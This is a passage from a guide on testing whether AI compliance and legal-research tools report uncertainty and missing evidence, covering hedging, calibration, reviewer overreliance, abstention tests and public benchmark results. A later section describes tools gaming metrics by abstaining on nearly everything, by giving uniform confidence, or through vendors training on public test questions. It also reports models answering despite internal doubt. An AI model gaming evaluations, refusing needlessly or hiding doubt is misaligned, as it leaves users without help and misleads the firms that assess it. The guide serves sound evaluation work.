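If the IT department can't find the encryption record by Thursday, the firm can also report what it knows so far. Mondaq's *L'omnibus Et Les Évolutions Pratiques Du RGPD* explains that the 72-hour limit often leads firms to send a first notification and add the results of their investigation later.

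The date matters because the rule may soon change. Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common Data Breach Notification Template* gives the current duty as notifying without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed a position on 21 October 2026 that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament agrees its own position.

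A tool that retrieved recent news without checking whether the proposed rules were in force could tell the firm that it had 96 hours to report. The firm might then report up to a day late, or apply the proposed high-risk test and not report at all.

Some disagreements between sources don't belong in the answer. Lewis Silkin describes the 96-hour deadline as a new proposal, while Mondaq attributes it to the European Commission's original text. Neither version is in force, so the firm doesn't need to know who proposed it first.

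### Hedging every answer

A tool that hedges every answer doesn't help readers choose what to check, and it may lead them to reject right answers. The results for impersonal hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of the harm. A hedge raised readers' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the assistant was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the assistant was right. The table applies these rates to a tool that gets 80 of 100 answers right.

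| Answers that carry a hedge | Right final decisions by readers |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| All 100 | 76 |
| 30, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones | 83 |
| Only the 20 wrong ones | 85 |

At these rates, hedging every answer would help only if the tool were wrong more than about 43% of the time. Even hedging only the wrong answers would add just three right decisions, because readers still accepted about half of the wrong answers that were hedged. Most of the benefit comes from having a reviewer check the 30 flagged answers, which would leave only 5 wrong if the reviewer corrected every error.

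These are rough estimates based on an exploratory analysis. Readers who have seen an assistant fail half the time may also react differently from users of a more accurate tool.

Standard disclaimers have the same fault as uniform hedges. Atf and Lewis propose a system that adds a disclaimer even when uncertainty is low, telling the user that the result "should be considered as a recommendation, not a definitive judgment". That sentence would fit any answer the tool gave. Developers can test a warning by pasting it under ten unrelated answers. If it fits all ten, it belongs in the terms of use or on the start page. A warning such as "The tool did not search the Irish regulator's guidance" is useful because it would not fit most of them.

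### False precision

The decimal in a confidence level of 83.7% usually means nothing, though it makes the figure look more reliable than "about 80%". In the earlier recalibration example, the 80 answers with the lowest scores were right 40% of the time, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. For a new answer with a score in that range, the tool can honestly report "about 40%" or "roughly 30 to 50%".

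Rounding doesn't help if the number has no basis, as when a tool tested only on Colorado law gets a Texas question. Replacing the number with "very likely" doesn't help either, because the phrase still implies a range of probabilities.

### Reviewers who approve what they expect

Reading a tool's answer first can make its errors harder to see, which matters because firms often rely on a human reviewer to catch them. When Kim's assistant was wrong, people who never saw its answer were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the first-person hedge group. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. These participants were not professional reviewers, so a compliance specialist may do better.

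Some apparent checks are also shallow. Kim's participants said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31 to 35%. One participant explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right. A reviewer who works this way would approve a real citation that doesn't support the claim. A firm should therefore record which sources reviewers open rather than rely on a box marked "checked".

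The content of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. An experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. A reviewer would probably find the exact passage from the rule more useful than the model's argument for its conclusion.

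The reviewer can write down an answer to important questions before seeing the tool's. This takes longer, so a firm might do it for a random sample and compare the results with ordinary reviews. The firm can also plant known errors among the tool's answers and count how many the reviewer catches.

The catch rate affects whether qualified answers are worth giving at all. The earlier calculation, in which an error cost nine points and a check cost 0.4, assumed that users who check find eight errors in nine. Suppose a reviewer catches only 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%. A qualified answer with probability p of being right then scores

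0.6p − 5.8(1 − p) = 6.4p − 5.8

This is above 0 only when p is more than about 91%, and an unqualified answer already scores higher there. The firm should then give an unqualified answer when p is above 90% and refer everything else, until its reviewers catch more of the errors.

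## How to test whether a tool reports what it does not know

An ordinary accuracy test contains only questions that have answers, so it can't show what a tool does when a fact it needs is missing. A transparency test also needs questions the tool should not answer, and an answer key that states what it should report instead. A firm can build a useful test from about 200 questions, and most of the work is writing the answer key.

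### Building the questions

The best test questions are ones that staff or clients have already asked, in their own words. People who write test questions tend to include every relevant fact, whereas a real user may attach one email and ask, "Do we need to report this?" A random sample of past questions will include few about rare but expensive matters, so the tester should add more of these and report their results separately.

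The easiest way to create a gap is to copy a complete question and remove information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets from researchers at Meta, does this with mathematics and science problems, pairing each original with a copy that omits the information before the final question. A tool that gives the same answer to both versions has probably missed the gap.

For a compliance tool, the tester can delete a fact from the client's file or take a document out of the collection.

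| Type of question | Example | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The Colorado pay-cut file, with a record of the objection | Answer |
| Fact withheld | The same file without that record | Ask whether the claimant objected |
| Document withheld | The federal appeal question, with the 60-day rule removed | Report that it found no rule on cases against federal agencies |
| False premise | How to file an assessment in a GDPR registry that doesn't exist | Correct the premise |
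| No settled answer | A point on which appeal courts disagree | Explain both positions and refer the question |
| Out of scope | A Texas claim put to the Colorado tool | Refer the question |

*AbstentionBench* also includes questions with unclear intent and questions whose answers have changed since the model's training. A compliance test can cover the second type with a question about a recently amended deadline.

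### Labelling, running and grading

Two experts should write the answer key independently, before either sees the tool's answers. If a question is incomplete, the key must name the missing item, because "more information is needed" would fit almost any file.

The experts will sometimes disagree. For the master's thesis *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) built a tool that scores security controls from 0 to 5 based on a company's documents. Two human assessors agreed on 72.2% of 90 assessments, and the tool agreed with their consensus on 81.1%. If each assessment has one right score, at least one assessor was wrong whenever they disagreed. An answer key written by just one of them would then be wrong on at least 14% of assessments on average, which is too many to show whether a tool is 95% accurate.

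A third expert can resolve disagreements caused by a slip or a missed document. If the experts still disagree about what the law requires, the question should be treated as having no settled answer. Official answer keys also need checking. The US government's unemployment tables, for example, omitted some laws.

The tester should then run the tool exactly as users will get it, with the same model, instructions, document collection and thresholds. Adding "say if you are unsure" for the test would change the tool being tested, because one such line can sharply reduce the number of questions a model answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told every model in *AA-Omniscience*, a public test of factual knowledge, to answer only if it was confident, so their results may not apply to a tool instructed always to help.

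Each reply needs three separate grades: whether the answer is correct, whether the tool abstained, and whether it named the planted gap. A reply such as "I can't determine eligibility from this file" abstains but doesn't tell the user what to look for. "The claimant is eligible, although the file shows no objection" names the gap but answers anyway, which is the mistake Westlaw AI made about Virginia.

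Long answers need a stricter rule, because one invented legal authority can ruin an otherwise sound memo. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, grades AI agents on 120 private legal tasks. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a task scores zero if the work contains any material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

### The measures

| Measure | Definition | Ideal value |
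|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level | 0 |
| Brier score | Average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where right is 1 and wrong is 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half | 1 |
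| Accuracy against coverage | Share of right answers above each threshold, shown beside the share of questions answered | 100% accuracy at full coverage |
| Wrong answers on unanswerable questions | Share of these questions that the tool answers anyway | 0% |
| Needless abstentions | Share of complete questions on which the tool abstains | 0% |
| Planted gaps reported | Share of withheld facts and documents that the tool names | 100% |

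Suppose a tool gives 100 answers to complete questions, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 points |

The calibration error is

0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.09

For the Brier score, a right answer marked 95% adds (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The total for all 100 answers is 21.1, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.211. The eight wrong answers marked 95% account for about a third of the total.

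The tool was right on 71 of the 100 questions. If it had given every answer 71% confidence, its Brier score would have been 0.206, slightly better than its actual score. Recalibrating the three confidence levels to 80%, 70% and 60% lowers the score to 0.199.

Recalibration leaves the AUROC at 0.61, while marking every answer 71% would give 0.50. The tool's confidence is therefore informative but weak, which is also clear from what happens at different thresholds:

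| Answers the tool gives | Share of the 100 | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those marked 95% | 40% | 80% | 8 |
| Those marked 80% or more | 70% | 76% | 17 |
| All | 100% | 71% | 29 |

A firm that needs 90% accuracy can't get it from this tool at any threshold.

None of these figures, including the calibration error, measures what the tool does when evidence is missing. Suppose the tool also abstained on another 10 complete questions, and the test included 60 questions with a fact or document withheld. Its needless abstention rate is 10 out of 110 complete questions, or 9%. It answered 24 of the 60 unanswerable questions as if nothing were missing, so its unsupported answer rate is 40%. It abstained on the other 36 and named the withheld item in 27 of them, which means it reported 45% of the planted gaps.

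### How many questions are enough

If a tool gets 45 of 50 questions right, its measured accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.083

or roughly 8 percentage points either way. A method that works better near 100% puts the range at about 79 to 96%. The result is therefore consistent with a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy, but also with a true accuracy of 80%. Using 200 questions instead of 50 would halve the margin. Asking the same 50 questions four times would not, because the repeated answers would tend to share the same errors.

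In the worked example, 80% of the 40 answers marked 95% were right, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the tool is almost certainly overconfident at that level. For the 30 answers marked 80%, the margin is about 16 points, so the 10-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy could easily be chance.

Chance also inflates the calibration error, because gaps in either direction add to it. A perfectly calibrated tool with the same three confidence levels and the same number of answers at each would still show an error of about 0.05 on average. If one tool scores 0.04 and another 0.06 on a test of this size, the difference is therefore no reason to prefer the first.

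Perfect results on a small number of planted gaps need similar caution. A tool that reports all 20 gaps in a test could still miss about one in seven in longer use.

### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A tool can score well on compliance questions without using the rule it was given. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models and up to 200 cases in each of 20 fields, including data protection, money laundering and online platform policies. Each model read a rule and a case, then answered "compliant" or "non-compliant".

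The researchers then repeated the cases after deleting the rule, replacing it with one from another field, or reversing it by changing "must" to "must not". The table shows the accuracy of the four general-purpose models, measured against the original verdict throughout.

| Rule given to the model | Verdicts that changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 90–92% |
| None | 5–8% | 88–92% |
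| From another field | 8–12% | 83–90% |
| Reversed | 6–14% | 80–90% |

The fifth model, a safety filter called Llama Guard 3, changed its verdict even less often, but it answered "compliant" almost every time and was right on only 51% of cases. The researchers had adapted it to a task its developer did not train it for, so its result isn't evidence about compliance tools in general.

Many of the case descriptions may have given away the verdict, which is a simpler explanation than that the models ignored the rules. If a description says that a company sold patients' records without their consent, a model hardly needs the rule to reach a verdict. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the dataset probably contains such clues.

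The researchers also looked at cases where deleting the rule turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 of these cases, and replacing the rule changed 73 to 78% of the verdicts in them. The researchers take this as a sign that models follow the rule when it matters, but replacing a rule also removes the original, so many of the same verdicts would change anyway. Only one of the four models clearly exceeded the rate expected by chance.

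The prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, which may have cut off the decisive part. All five models were fairly old, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. When that model judged statements against contract extracts, changing the statement altered 32% of its verdicts, so the result depends heavily on the type of question. Telling the models to quote the relevant clause first did not significantly improve any of them, and it made one slightly worse.

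The study doesn't show whether the models would have reported the missing rule, because the prompt allowed only a one-word verdict. A test of an advisory tool should let the tool report that a rule is missing. The tester can run each compliance question again with the rule removed. If the tool still gets nearly all of them right, the questions can't show whether it applies the rules, and the tester should replace them with questions that can't be answered without the rule.

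A model may also remember a well-known rule from training, so it is better to test with an invented one. For example, the tester could add a fictional regulation with a 45-day deadline to a test copy of the collection, change the deadline to 25 days, and check that the answer changes too.

### What public tests show

The most current public results come from AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 topics in six fields, including law and business. Models answer without search tools. A right answer adds a point and a wrong one subtracts one, on a scale from −100 to 100. In the original November 2025 version, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero.

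On the October 2026 version of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. These scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones because the two versions use different questions. But the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the best models have clearly improved a lot.

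The page also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully right, including partial answers and abstentions. The table compares this rate with the share of wrong answers among the questions answered. Most of the figures are calculated from the published scores, and the last row leaves out partial answers.

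| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Partial answer or none | about 10% | about 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of replies that were not right | about 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | about 24% | about 7% |

An advertiser could therefore report a "hallucination rate" of 22%, 24% or 69% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same test. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had 81%. But Haiku was right on only 16% of questions, compared with 39% for GPT-5. As a result, slightly more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong, and Haiku's share was marginally higher.

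Other tests use the term differently. The August 2026 study of legal research systems, for example, counted every answer with even one unsupported claim. A buyer should ask what a developer counted as an error and what total it divided by before comparing two rates, including any in the developer's system card (the safety and testing report published with a new model).

In the table, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which will nearly always be true of compliance advice. This comparison applies only to answers from memory, and retrieval may change it.

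*AbstentionBench* is more relevant to missing evidence. In its published results, two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without it. They often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution, yet still fail to abstain. The *AbstentionBench* results are for models such as GPT-4o and o1, and current models may behave differently. A buyer with some technical help can check by running the published *AbstentionBench* code on a chosen model.

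SimpleQA, which several of the earlier experiments used, contained some wrong reference answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaces it with 1,000 filtered and corrected questions and improves the instructions for the model that grades the answers. Its results are more reliable, but it still tests short answers from memory. The paper that introduced SimpleQA, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), left open whether models that do well on short answers are also more accurate in long ones.

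These tests also reveal little about stated confidence. Artificial Analysis runs one other benchmark, HLE-Diamond, with a prompt that requests a confidence score for every answer, but its methodology describes only accuracy results. Public results can help a firm choose which models to try, but the firm will have to measure calibration and gap reporting itself.

### Passing without being transparent

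A tool that abstains on every question never gives a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate is 0%. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, it would also have scored 0 on the original AA-Omniscience scale and ranked fourth of the 36 models. A milder case appeared in a later edition of the leaderboard, before the October update, where the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. That rate means the model declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right, so it doesn't show how much the model knew. Reporting coverage and needless abstentions beside the hallucination rate shows when a tool has achieved a low rate by abstaining too often.

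A tool that always reports the same confidence can have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC will show that its ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A tool that bases its confidence only on how hard a question looks can score well on both measures. A tester can detect this by having the tool rate opposite answers to the same question and checking whether both get the same high rating.

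A lenient grader might also accept a standard disclaimer as an abstention, because *AbstentionBench* counts a reply as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. The same disclaimer would then count against the tool on complete questions, but only if the test includes enough of them.

Even the share of planted gaps that a tool reports can mislead. A Colorado tool that asked every user whether the claimant had objected would catch every file from which the objection was missing, but it would be wrong to ask when the complete file records the objection. The tester should therefore also count how often the tool reports a gap that isn't there.

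Vendors may also tune a tool to questions they have seen. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions from the new version of its test and now compares scores on public and private questions. When the new version came out, scores on the two sets differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. If a later model does much better on the public questions, its developer may have trained it on them. A buyer can protect its own test by keeping most of the questions private and writing some new ones for each round.

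### Unreliable graders

Grading hundreds of replies takes experts a long time, so testers often use a language model instead. The grader in *AbstentionBench* matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. Suppose a grader with that accuracy mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, and a tool abstains on 30 of 100 unanswerable questions. The grader will correctly label about 26 of the abstentions and mislabel about 8 of the 70 answers as abstentions, giving a measured abstention rate of 35%. For a tool that abstains on 90% of the questions, the measured rate would be about 80%. The grader's errors therefore make the difference between the two tools look smaller than it is.

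If the error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. For this grader, the true rate is

(measured rate − 0.12) / 0.76

which turns 35% back into about 30%. The correction fails if the grader makes different mistakes on different tools, for instance by missing abstentions that one tool words unusually.

Jackson and colleagues chose their grading model by comparing four models' grades with human grades. A firm can make the same comparison by having an expert grade 100 randomly chosen replies without seeing the model's grades. The expert should also grade every reply in which the model found a serious error or was unsure.

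Testers need to decide in advance how to grade partially correct answers. In one example from AA-Omniscience, the correct figure was 24.8, and graders had to mark "25" as partially correct because the question asked for one decimal place. In compliance work, "about a month" might be harmless in a general explanation but wrong as the answer to a question about a 30-day deadline.

A grader may also favour replies from its own family of models. To reduce this risk, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three developers for some of its tests. A firm that uses only one grader should at least choose one from a different developer than the tool's model.

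### Monitoring after release

A test result describes the tool on the day of the test, so the firm should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, the instructions or the document collection. Because vendors don't always announce such changes, it also helps to run a small fixed set of questions every week and look for sudden shifts in the answers, confidence levels or abstention rate.

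Live answers also need random checks, since users may start to ask about subjects the test did not cover. Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks because users don't notice every error.

Suppose a tool normally gets 90% of its answers right, and a firm has an expert check 50 random answers a month. The firm could investigate whenever the expert finds 10 or more errors. If the error rate is still 10%, this will happen by chance in about one month in 40. If the error rate has doubled to 20%, the firm has a 56% chance of detecting the change in any one month and a 91% chance of detecting it within three months. A firm that can't wait three months to discover such a decline needs to check more answers each month.

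Random checks are less useful for evidence gaps, because the expert may not know what is missing from a real file. The firm can instead send a few test files with planted gaps through the tool each month, just as it plants errors to test its reviewers.

When a law changes, the tester has to update the answer key and can add a question about the change. For example, if the proposed 96-hour deadline for reporting data breaches becomes law, the tester can describe one breach from the day before the new rule takes effect and another from the day after, and check that the tool applies the right deadline to each.
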